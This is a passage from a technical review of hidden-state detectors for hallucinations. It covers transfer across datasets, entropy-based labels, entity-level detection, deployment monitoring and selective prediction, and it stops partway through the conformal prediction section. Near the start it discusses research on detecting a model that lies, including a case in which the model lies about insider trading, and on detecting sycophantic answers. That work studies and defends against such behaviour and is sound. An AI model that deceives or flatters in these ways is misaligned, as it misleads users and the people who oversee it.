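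To find shared directions, Ying and colleagues trained a detector on all domains at once, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated the process several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they trained new detectors on single domains. These were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others, so the hidden states contained both shared and domain-specific directions.

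It is less clear that the shared direction is a single thing in the model. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of a smaller Llama model along different directions as it processed factual questions. Shifting along most of the domain-specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, but shifting along the general direction slightly weakened it. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones. That would fit Azizian and colleagues' finding that adding up seven separate detectors works about as well as training one detector on all seven datasets.

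### A model in which both results hold

Extending the earlier worked example shows how separate training can fail and joint training succeed on the same data. Hallucinated and correct answers again differ by 1 standard deviation on a truth feature, which all datasets now share. They also differ by 2 standard deviations on a shortcut feature that changes from dataset to dataset, such as length in one and tone in another. All features are independent with variance 1.

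Detectors trained on two different datasets have weights of $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 2)$, with a cosine of 0.2. Each has an AUROC of 0.94 on its own dataset and 0.62 on the other. A detector trained on an equal mixture of $k$ datasets gives the truth feature a weight of 1 and each shortcut a weight of $2/k$. Its AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{4}{k}\right)}\right) \text{ on the training datasets and } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,(1 + 4/k)}}\right) \text{ on a new one.}$$

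Now suppose the datasets share no feature, and each has only its own, strong enough to give the same 0.94. The table compares the two cases.

| Training datasets | Shared feature: training datasets | Shared feature: new dataset | No shared feature: training datasets | No shared feature: new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
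| 40 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Even if tasks share a truth feature, detectors trained on single datasets learn very different directions and transfer badly, which is what Azizian and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found. Training on two datasets instead of one raises the score on a new dataset by only 0.03, so the small gain that CH-Wang and colleagues saw from mixing two tasks is weak evidence against a common signal. With 40 training datasets, the shortcuts nearly average out, and the detector scores close to the 0.76 that the truth feature gives by itself.

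The test with fitted combinations is also inconclusive. In this model, all seven detectors share a truth feature, yet the best combination of six has an AUROC of 0.71 on the seventh dataset, compared with 0.94 for that dataset's own detector. The seventh detector does better because it has also learned the shortcut in its own dataset.

A high score on the training datasets doesn't show whether they share a feature either. A detector trained on two datasets scores 0.89 on them if they share a feature and 0.87 if they don't, so only a test on a new dataset can distinguish the two cases. In the table, the gap between these scores grows as more datasets join the mixture, because each dataset's own feature adds noise to all the others. Real features may not add this noise. For example, a feature that responds to mismatches in restaurant records may hardly vary across quiz answers. If every dataset's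 feature were inactive in the others, a joint detector could still score 0.94 on all of them without any shared signal.

### What the mixtures can show

| Study | Training mixture | Source of the wrong items | Training domains | Unseen tasks or domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | 2 tasks | The model's own errors | Not reported for mixtures | Well above random flags on one task of three |
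| Azizian and colleagues | 6 or 7 datasets | The model's own errors | Close to specialized detectors | Substantial drop |
| Liu and colleagues | 41 datasets, 14 tasks | Mostly multiple-choice options or text by GPT-4 | 79% with the test datasets added | About 70% |
| Ying and colleagues | All of their test domains | Mostly written statements, some of the model's own lies | As good as the best single-domain detectors | No test of the full mixture |

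Liu and colleagues report the most favourable result on unseen tasks, using the broadest mixture of tasks but also the most artificial errors. Azizian and colleagues used errors that models had made themselves, but only six training datasets, of which three or four were general-knowledge questions or reading comprehension. Either difference could explain why Liu and colleagues saw moderate transfer while Azizian and colleagues saw a substantial drop. The two groups also used different measures, with Liu and colleagues reporting accuracy and Azizian and colleagues AUROC. A mixture of dozens of tasks, with models' own errors and several tasks held out, would be a much better test of whether a common signal exists.

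Ying and colleagues showed that one direction can separate true from false in all the domains they trained on. They did not test the effect of leaving one domain out of the full mixture, and their results on sycophancy suggest that this could change the result. Detectors trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of only 0.62 on sycophantic answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and 0.59 on those from the 8-billion-parameter one. The joint detector did well on sycophancy after being trained on labelled examples of it.

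Further training can also change the relationship between domains. On the base versions of the same two Llama models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants, the detectors for ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophancy. Two Qwen models showed a similar pattern, but only when the detectors had a stronger penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues recommend training detectors on the most varied data available, and they warn that a detector trained this way may still miss a new kind of deception.

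## Training methods that aim for better transfer

Training on many datasets and asking the model to judge a statement first are two ways to make a detector depend less on its training data. Researchers have also changed the labels, the tokens that the detector reads, and the kind of text it learns from. All of these methods have shown encouraging transfer results, but some tests change only the set of questions, while others also change the task, the length of the text or the model that wrote it.

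### Predicting disagreement instead of mistakes

Correctness labels depend on facts outside the model, so a detector trained on them may just learn which topics in its dataset the model tends to get wrong. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) instead used labels that measure how much the model's answers vary across several attempts at the same question, which depends only on the model. For example, a model that has learned the capital of France should answer "Paris" every time rather than varying between cities such as Naples, Rome and Berlin.

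Their measure of this variation, semantic entropy, compares meanings instead of wordings. It takes three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if another language model judges that each implies the other, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris".
3. Let $p_k$ be the share of answers in group $k$, and calculate

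$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k.$$

$H$ is 0 when all ten answers agree and $\log 10 = 2.30$ when all ten differ. Here are three possible results for "What is the capital of Australia?":

| Sampled answers | $H$ |
|---|---|
| Canberra (10) | 0 |
| Canberra (5), Sydney (3), Melbourne (2) | 1.03 |
| Sydney (10) | 0 |

Kossen and colleagues then divided the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, choosing the boundary that made the entropy values within each group as similar as possible. For each question, they had the model write one more answer, always choosing the most probable token, and trained logistic regression to predict the question's group from that answer's hidden states. Training requires ten extra answers per question but no reference answers or human labels. Once trained, the detector needs only one answer per question.

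The tests covered five language models and four sets of questions: TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open, which consists of real Google searches. The models answered from memory, in a few words or a single sentence. For comparison, Kossen and colleagues trained conventional detectors on the same number of answers, labelled correct or incorrect. On new questions from the training dataset, the two kinds of detector had average AUROCs within three points of each other. On other datasets, the entropy detectors did better for every model:

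| Language model | Average gain in AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.105 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.099 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.077 |
| Llama-2-70B (two tests) | 0.079 and 0.022 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.062 |

The paper is inconsistent about which data was held out. According to a figure caption, the detectors were trained on every dataset except the test dataset, but according to the more detailed appendix, they were trained on one dataset and tested on the other three. If the appendix is right, the comparison puts correctness labels at their greatest disadvantage, because a detector trained on one dataset has no other training data to weaken its reliance on patterns specific to that dataset. The entropy detectors' lead might be smaller over a detector trained on correctness labels from several datasets.

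Overfitting may also have widened the gap. The detectors took input from five neighbouring layers, which is 20,480 numbers for Llama-2-7B, and were trained on at most 2,000 answers with a standard penalty on large weights. Rathmayr and colleagues found severe overfitting with fewer input numbers and over seven times as many training examples. Kossen and colleagues suggest that correctness labels are noisier than entropy labels, in which case overfitting would have hurt the conventional detectors more.

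### Errors that the entropy label misses

The third row of the Australian example shows the main weakness of this method. A model that always answers "Sydney" is wrong, but its entropy is zero, so it gets the same training label as a model that always answers "Canberra". A detector that predicts entropy more accurately will therefore miss such mistakes more consistently.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. Its sampled answers vary on 30 of those 50, and on the other 20 it gives the same wrong answer every time. Its answers also vary on 10 of the 50 questions it gets right. A detector that perfectly separated high-entropy questions from low-entropy ones would catch 30 of the 50 errors (60%) and flag 10 of the 50 correct answers (20%). Its AUROC would be ½(1 + 0.6 − 0.2) = 0.70, and more training data would not raise it.

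Entropy is also measured per question, so every answer to the same question gets the same label. When the samples split between Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, the label is "high" whichever answer the user sees. The trivia data from Servedio and colleagues, where each question has about as many right answers as wrong ones, would therefore be an especially hard test for this method.

Detectors trained on entropy labels can also learn shortcuts. BioASQ contains many yes–no questions, which allow only two meanings, so their entropy can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ even when the model is guessing. Llama-2-7B's average entropy on TriviaQA was 1.84. A detector can therefore predict entropy on BioASQ largely by recognizing yes–no questions, which Kossen and colleagues suspected after seeing very high scores from the early layers.

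Still, the detectors respond to more than the type of question. When Kossen and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each TriviaQA question, the true average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The detector's estimated probability of high entropy also fell, from mostly around 0.9, although its training data contained no passages.

The evidence supports transfer between sets of short factual questions, but not to RAGTruth, where the detector's published scores were about the same as those of a rule that uses only the task. Even on factual questions, sampling ten answers worked better than predicting the result of sampling.

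### Labels that the answer alone cannot predict

Bhandari and colleagues kept the correctness labels but tried to make the shortcuts useless. As described earlier, they append "True" or "False" to each answer and train the detector to predict whether the word fits:

| Answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

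Because all four combinations are equally common in training, neither the answer nor the appended word predicts the label by itself.

They trained only on TriviaQA and tested on the questions from HaluEval and PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and things. The language models wrote all the answers, so the difference in length between HaluEval's prewritten answers did not affect the results. The last column below is for a linear detector with the $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ weights derived earlier. All figures are AUROCs.

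| Language model | Test questions | Ordinary labels, MLP | Balanced labels, MLP | Balanced labels, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.711 |
| | HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.703 |
| | PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 | 0.558 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.687 | 0.610 |
| | HaluEval | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| | PopQA | 0.642 | 0.678 | 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.615 | 0.732 | 0.632 |
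| | HaluEval | 0.607 | 0.678 | 0.643 |
| | PopQA | 0.585 | 0.573 | 0.595 |

The balanced MLP performed better in five of six transfer tests, with larger gains for Gemma (0.09 and 0.11) than for Llama (0.02 and 0.04).

### Whether balancing removes the shortcuts

An MLP could still use answer length, because it sees the answer and the appended word together. Suppose that 80% of correct answers are short and 80% of wrong ones are long. An MLP can learn the rule that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones, which would be right 80% of the time. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

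From length and the word alone, a linear detector can only add a contribution from each, and in this example any such sum has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. To do better, the detector needs hidden states in which the language model has already combined the two. Computing whether "True" suits an answer is of some use to the model, but computing whether it suits the answer's length is of hardly any.

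The linear detector's results are therefore better evidence of a signal related to truth, even though its scores are mostly lower. Its score fell by 0.01 on Gemma from TriviaQA to HaluEval and rose slightly on the other two models. It also beat the MLP with ordinary labels in five of the six transfer tests, though by less than 0.02 each time on PopQA.

The improvement may come from the token the detectors read rather than from the balanced labels. The ordinary detectors read the last token of the answer, while the balanced ones read the appended word, where the model may be processing whether "True" belongs there. In earlier experiments, putting a statement inside a question about its truth improved transfer without any balancing. The Qwen results also suggest that the token matters. Balanced labels should not help on TriviaQA itself, where shortcuts are useful, but the AUROC rose from 0.615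 to 0.732. This comparison is rough because the ordinary Qwen detector was tested on a smaller subset of those questions. Training a detector with ordinary labels at the appended word would separate the two effects.

Balancing the labels also doesn't seem to have made the detectors less dependent on a broader cue, question difficulty. The validation data keeps every distinct answer the model sampled for each question, while the test data keeps at most one correct and one wrong answer, so recognizing hard questions helps less on the test data. AUROC was 0.05 to 0.08 lower on the test data than on the validation data, and for each language model the drop was almost the same with balanced labels as with ordinary ones. Choosing the settings on the validation data could have caused some of the drop.

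The trained detector also depends on the appended word. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the MLP to answers without the word, it had an AUROC of 0.70 on Gemma but did not clearly beat chance on Llama or Qwen. A user would have to append the word to every answer, which adds little computation.

PopQA's automatic labels count requests for clarification as wrong. These requests made up 22% of Llama's sampled responses on PopQA and 16% of Qwen's, compared with about 1% on TriviaQA. All three datasets consist of short factual questions, and none of the models had more than about 3 billion parameters. The method therefore transfers to new question sets, at least in small models, but nobody has shown that it transfers to other tasks.

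Compressing hidden states can hurt a detector much more on some datasets than on others. Bhandari and colleagues compressed Gemma's 2,304-number hidden states to the 32 directions with the most variation in the training data. The MLP kept 82% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and 86% on HaluEval, but only 26% on PopQA. With 256 directions, it lost nothing on PopQA. Choosing the amount of compression based on TriviaQA could therefore discard much of the information the detector uses on other datasets.

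### Reading the question at a middle layer

In *HALT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) change the detector's input. Their detector reads the hidden states of the question, before the model has written any of its answer. They chose a middle layer because they expected the final layers to discard signs of uncertainty that aren't needed to choose the next token.

The detector is a small transformer with 4 to 30 million weights. It takes the vectors for all the question's tokens and learns how much each should count, which avoids having to pick one position or average them. GPT-4o produced the training labels by comparing the model's answers with reference answers. A second version of the detector also uses the answer's tokens.

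The table shows AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on professional and academic subjects, and WebQuestions contains factual questions about particular people, places and things.

| Method | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from sampled answers | 0.785 | 0.802 | 0.741 | 0.807 |
| Question only, trained on the same dataset | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.840 |
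| Question and answer, trained on the same dataset | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.877 |
| Trained on all four datasets | 0.942 | 0.888 | 0.868 | 0.872 |

Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a detector on layer 19 hidden states for each of four datasets and tested it on the other three. Most of the AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.93. They conclude that the middle layers hold signals that don't depend on the dataset.

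The four datasets have a lot in common, though. In each, the model answers a single question from memory, the correct answer is known, and GPT-4o assigns the label. Three of the four ask open-ended questions about general knowledge, so half of the twelve transfers are between very similar datasets. Azizian and colleagues also found that ordinary logistic regression transferred well between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. Moving to or from MMLU-Pro is a larger change because its questions are multiple-choice and often need several steps of reasoning.

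Bhatnagar and colleagues didn't run the same transfer test on a conventional detector, so their result doesn't show that the middle layer or the small transformer improved transfer. Sampling-based semantic entropy, which uses no training data, scored between 0.74 and 0.81. A transferred detector at the bottom of the 0.75–0.93 range was no more accurate than semantic entropy, although it took much less compute to run.

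The results support a fairly narrow use, which is estimating whether the model knows the answer to a factual question. Bhatnagar and colleagues say that their method can't detect logical mistakes in reasoning or errors that the model learned from incorrect training data. The question-only version must also give the same score to every answer to a question, right or wrong.

### Labelling single names and dates

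A long answer can contain dozens of facts, so one label for the whole answer does little to identify its errors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to mark individual entities, such as names, dates and citations.

Obeso and colleagues began with LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for detailed factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, including requests for biographies, citations and summaries of court cases. Language models gave long answers to these requests. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

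These labels are noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In another check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The detector scores every token, and an entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. This suits cases such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. During training, the loss gradually shifts from single tokens to whole entities:

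$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\big).$$

Here BCE is the binary cross-entropy used to train MIND, $p_i$ is the score of token $i$, $y_i$ is its label, and $y_s$ is the label of entity $s$. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. As $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, the detector no longer has to give every token of a false entity a high score, as long as it gives one to at least one token.

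Obeso and colleagues tested a plain linear detector and one with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model's weights. Adapters make the hidden states easier to classify, but they can change what the model writes. With a penalty on such changes, the detector kept an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's output was almost unaffected.

### From long answers to medicine, trivia and mathematics

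The training data for the main results combined long answers from five language models with short TriviaQA answers. HealthBench (medical requests) and MATH (mathematics problems) were held out. The "best baseline" is the highest of three scores based on the model's uncertainty: perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy.

| Test data | Llama-3.1-8B: best baseline | Linear | LoRA | Llama-3.3-70B: best baseline | Linear | LoRA |
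|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (held out) | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (held out) | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The detectors' scores did not drop on HealthBench, while those of the uncertainty baselines fell by 0.07 to 0.10. This is one of the best transfer results in this literature, but it only tests a change of topic. The HealthBench answers are long, like the training answers, and the training requests already covered subjects such as how viruses copy their DNA. Obeso and colleagues also used the same kind of labels for both datasets, based on Claude's web searches. Claude is more likely to find no evidence for obscure details, and an entity without evidence is labeled hallucinated even if it is real. A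 detector that had partly learned to flag obscure names would have kept that advantage on HealthBench.

MATH is much further from the training data, because its errors are mistakes in reasoning and there are no entities to mark. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and they suggest that the detectors have picked up a broader signal of correctness. But harder problems tend to need longer solutions, which have more tokens that could score high by chance, so part of the result could come from length. A comparison with solution length alone would help show how much. Semantic entropy also slightly beat the linear detector on the 8-billion-parameter model.

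A separate experiment with linear detectors on Llama-3.1-8B compared training on long answers, from LongFact, with training on short ones, from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, detectors trained only on LongFact came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on TriviaQA. On LongFact, detectors trained only on TriviaQA remained about 0.10 behind those trained on LongFact, however many examples they had. Short answers are far cheaper to label, but they aren't a substitute for long ones as training data. A plausible reason is that a TriviaQA detector learns from one entity in a nearly fixed position, whereas entities in a long answer follow varied text.

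Even within LongFact, the detectors missed many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the LoRA detectors caught about 70% of the hallucinated ones and the linear detectors about 60%. The method also isn't designed for false relationships between real entities, such as when an answer credits a real discovery to the wrong real scientist. Claude sometimes handled such cases by marking a whole phrase.

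### Text written by another model

Obeso and colleagues also trained a LoRA detector for each of five models on that model's own answers, then ran the other four models' answers through the same model to test the detector on them. The AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for the model's own text. Detectors built on larger models consistently did better, and text written by larger models was harder to check. A small model may lack some of the facts that a large model states correctly, so its detector can wrongly flag true statements.

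The source of the training text also mattered little. A detector for Mistral-Small-24B performed about equally well whether it was trained on that model's own answers or on those of Llama-3.1-8B, with differences of at most 0.02. MIND, by contrast, did worse when its training text came from another model, perhaps partly because its automatic labels were unreliable.

Rathmayr and colleagues' method relies entirely on the separate "observer" model described earlier, which reads text written by other models. They weren't aware of any earlier work that took this approach, although Obeso and colleagues had done so in their tests a year before.

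Changing which model wrote the responses had little effect on the detector's accuracy. Rathmayr and colleagues retrained the detector, leaving out one of RAGTruth's six models at a time. With training set size held constant, AUROC changed by less than 0.01 on average. However, the detector had already seen the other five models' answers to the same prompts. When they also left the test prompts out of training, the average change was −0.003. They estimate that an unfamiliar model lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so the test doesn't cover the more polished errors that newer models may make.

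### Whether the observer's detector reads more than the task

Some of the AUROC of almost 0.9 on all of RAGTruth could come from recognizing the task or the writer, so scores for single writers are more informative. The table compares the detector with Qwen2.5-14B as its observer to the rule that flags only data-to-text responses.

| Writer | Task rule | Observer's detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
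| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The detector beats the rule for all four models, but for GPT-4 the difference is well within the margin of error, because only 42 of its 450 responses contain hallucinations. Within single tasks, where the rule scores 0.50, the detector's AUROC was 0.88 on data-to-text, 0.86 on question answering and 0.84 on summaries. These scores are far above what Dubanowska and colleagues measured within tasks for Llama-2-7B, but each still combines responses from six models, and knowing which model wrote a response also helps to predict its label. Response length explains little of the overall score, since AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when Rathmayr and colleagues compared responses of similar length.

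Together, the breakdowns make it likely that the detector recognizes unsupported content. Separate scores for each combination of writer and task would settle this, but each combination has 150 test responses, so those scores would be imprecise.

Rathmayr and colleagues also averaged the detector's score with the score from LettuceDetect, a classifier that reads only the text and marks unsupported passages. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.924 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone, so the hidden states add information that LettuceDetect does not get from the text.

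### From RAGTruth to HaluEval

Moving to a different benchmark was harder. Without any retraining, the four observers' detectors had these AUROCs on HaluEval:

| HaluEval task | AUROC across four observers |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.84–0.94 |
| Dialogue | 0.68–0.80 |
| Summaries | 0.64–0.70 |

Three of the four observers scored higher on HaluEval's question-answering items than on RAGTruth itself, which is suspicious for a transfer test. Response length is a shortcut in both benchmarks, and length alone gives an AUROC of 0.71 on RAGTruth's question-answering items. A detector that had partly learned to recognize length would also benefit from this shortcut on HaluEval. Rathmayr and colleagues ran the test on responses of similar length only on RAGTruth, so it can't rule this out.

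The results on dialogue and summaries are more believable and show a partial loss of performance. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, so a lower score on dialogue is unsurprising. But it does contain summaries, and AUROC on those still fell by 0.10 to 0.17. The method therefore works well with a new writer but much less well on a new dataset, even when the task has the same name.

A detector that reads only the question, like that of Bhatnagar and colleagues, would not work in this setting. On RAGTruth, the observer's hidden state just before the response begins gave an AUROC of only 0.52, because six models answered the same prompt and the hidden state at that point is the same for all six responses.

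Rathmayr and colleagues also trained detectors on question-answering data without source passages, labeled for whether each answer was correct. For three of the observers, this set had 428,619 examples, 28 times as many as RAGTruth's training set. These detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.72 on RAGTruth. They differed from the detectors trained on RAGTruth in layer, numeric precision and compression, but they scored 0.08 to 0.21 lower even when the RAGTruth-trained detectors were uncompressed. Training on examples that matched the intended use, with passages included and labels for unsupported content, worked better than training on far more examples that didn't match it.

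## Using detectors in deployed systems

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a week and 500 of them are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong answers and also flags 10% of the correct ones. When users start asking about a new subject, it catches only 55% of the wrong answers and flags 45% of the correct ones. These figures are invented, but the drop is realistic. If the detector's scores for correct and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, AUROC falls from about 0.93 to 0.57.

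| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 | 275 |
| Correct answers flagged | 950 | 4,275 |
| All flags | 1,350 | 4,550 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 6% |
| Wrong answers missed | 100 | 225 |

Only 5% of answers are wrong, so most flags are false alarms even before the shift. After the shift, reviewers would find almost as many wrong answers by checking the same number of answers at random.

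The operator would see the number of flags more than triple. But without checking answers, they couldn't tell whether the detector had failed or the chatbot had started making more mistakes. They might raise the threshold until the detector flagged 1,350 answers a week again. Under the same normal distributions, those flags would include only about 97 of the 500 errors.

Labeling a sample of new answers would expose the problem. Among 50 randomly chosen flagged answers, a reviewer should find about 15 errors before the shift and about three after it. The reviewer also needs to check a sample of unflagged answers to estimate how many errors the detector misses. Among 300 of those, they should find three or four errors before the shift and about 12 after it.

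### A test before deployment

A random split of one dataset can't predict this kind of failure, because the test items share the training data's shortcuts. A better test takes the published guidelines on baselines and second datasets and adds rules about what the developer may tune:

1. Gather several labelled datasets that differ in task, length and source. Train on all but one, test on that one, and repeat until each dataset has had its turn.
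2. Choose the layer, the token position and the threshold using only the training datasets.
3. Include answers that the deployed model wrote itself, with the same prompts and settings it will have in use.
4. Score the same items with simple baselines, such as answer length and token probabilities.
5. Report the share of errors caught and the share of false alarms for each dataset separately.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) followed a similar plan in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for a detector of cyberattack requests. They trained it on ordinary traffic from one Google product and validated and tested it on traffic from another. They set the threshold using harmless prompts unrelated to coding, while the harmless prompts in the final test were all about coding. This made the test harder and more realistic than a random split.

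A test on held-out datasets covers only the shifts that someone thought to include. But if the detector performs worse than token probabilities on those datasets, there is little reason to expect it to do better on live traffic.

### What OpenHalDet measures

OpenHalDet covers more kinds of output than most benchmarks, including code and calls to external tools. The table shows AUROCs for SAPLMA and for perplexity, which needs no training.

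| Scenario | Llama-3.1-8B: SAPLMA | Llama-3.1-8B: perplexity | Qwen3-8B: SAPLMA | Qwen3-8B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Summaries | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Science problems | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Code | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
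| Tool calls | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

SAPLMA beats perplexity in almost every test, but its score ranges from 0.60 to 0.93. A developer who tested it only on tool calls would greatly overestimate how well it works on summaries.

These are in-distribution results, with 60% of each dataset used for training and 20% for testing. Li and colleagues also used the whole test set to decide whether high or low scores count as "hallucinated", and none of their AUROCs is below 0.5. Choosing the direction this way hides reversed rankings and inflates AUROCs near chance, especially on small test sets. One of the two coding datasets had only 33 test items for Llama-3.2-3B, and SAPLMA's AUROC of 0.78 on it had a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.94.

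Li and colleagues say that their benchmark is not enough to certify detectors for high-stakes use, which would also require validation on the specific task, human review and monitoring.

In their measurements with Llama-3.2-3B, SAPLMA took 4.6 seconds to process up to 100 examples, while most methods that sample five extra answers took over 430 seconds. However, SAPLMA's AUROC averaged only 0.58 in these small runs, against 0.77 for perplexity. On the full versions of the same four datasets, SAPLMA scored higher, at about 0.72 against 0.67 for perplexity. The small runs left at most 60 examples for training and about 20 for testing, so the scores are rough, but they suggest that a few dozen labeled examples are too few to train an MLP.

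### Labels, thresholds and retraining after launch

In the opening example, a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 50 errors. That is enough to measure AUROC with a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04 and easily distinguish a working detector (0.93) from a failed one (0.57). If errors are rare, the operator can save effort by checking a larger share of the flagged answers than of the unflagged ones and weighting the results to match the real traffic.

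If the detector still ranks answers well and only its scores have shifted, the same labels can be used to set a new threshold, as was done for SAPLMA on generated sentences. If a threshold flags 10 of 100 correct answers, its actual false-alarm rate is roughly 4% to 16%, so setting it precisely requires several hundred labeled correct answers.

If a detector no longer reliably scores hallucinations higher than correct answers, it has to be retrained, which takes more data. Lee and colleagues found that 500 examples were not enough to recover the lost performance. With only a few hundred labeled examples, it is probably better to add them to a varied training set and use one of the methods that transfer better than to train on those examples alone.

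A developer who updates the language model needs to train a new detector. They can run the old labelled texts through the new model to get new hidden states, but should also label some of the new model's answers, since its mistakes may be different. They should retest the detector after changing the prompt format or numeric precision. Using a separate observer model to read the chatbot's answers avoids some of this work, because the observer's hidden states stay comparable when the chatbot changes. The detector still needs testing on the new chatbot's errors.

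### Withholding doubtful answers

A system can also use the detector's score to decide whether to answer at all, which is called selective prediction. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used a calibration set of labelled answers to choose the most permissive threshold that kept the error rate among released answers within a target, such as 10%. Coverage is the share of questions that the system still answers.

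Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy, calculated from ten sampled answers, with a logistic regression detector that reads the hidden state just before the answer begins and predicts whether the answer will be correct. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero, but the detector often gave the wrong ones a higher risk, so they combined the two signals with a second logistic regression. The table shows AUROCs on TriviaQA. In the last column, a detector that predicts entropy replaces the ten samples.

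| Language model | Semantic entropy | Correctness detector | Both | Correctness detector with predicted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.776 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.788 |

Phillips and colleagues found that adding the correctness detector to token probabilities, the signal that takes the least compute, raised AUROC in 10 of 12 pairs of model and dataset. Adding it to semantic entropy raised AUROC in only 5 of the 12. They conclude that combining signals generally helps, which holds for token probabilities but not for semantic entropy. One possible reason is that the combination relied too much on the correctness detector, since they trained both on the same examples. The combination with token probabilities still looks worthwhile on TriviaQA,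 where its AUROC averaged 0.82, about the same as semantic entropy, without the ten extra answers that semantic entropy needs.

A good AUROC didn't guarantee that the system met its error target. Phillips and colleagues measured the average gap between target and actual error rates for targets from 5% to 30%. Adding the correctness detector to semantic entropy cut the gap from 21.5 points to 5.7 for Gemma on TriviaQA, but raised it from 19.7 points to 38.9 for Qwen on biomedical questions. On a harder medical set, where the models answered at most 23% of questions correctly, no method got the average gap much below 20 points for any model. Part of that gap comes from the scoring rule, which assigns the model's full error rate to a system that never answers.

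The calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, with about 150 questions in each. These gaps therefore appeared without any distribution shift.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction replaces the informal choice of threshold with one that carries a mathematical guarantee. Let $f(h)$ be the detector's confidence that an answer is correct, and suppose the operator wants at most a share $\alpha$ of wrong answers to get through. The method has three steps:

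1. Collect $n$ wrong answers that the detector has not seen in training.
2. Sort them by confidence, from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold $\tau$ to the confidence at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and release only answers with a higher confidence.

For a new wrong answer, this gives

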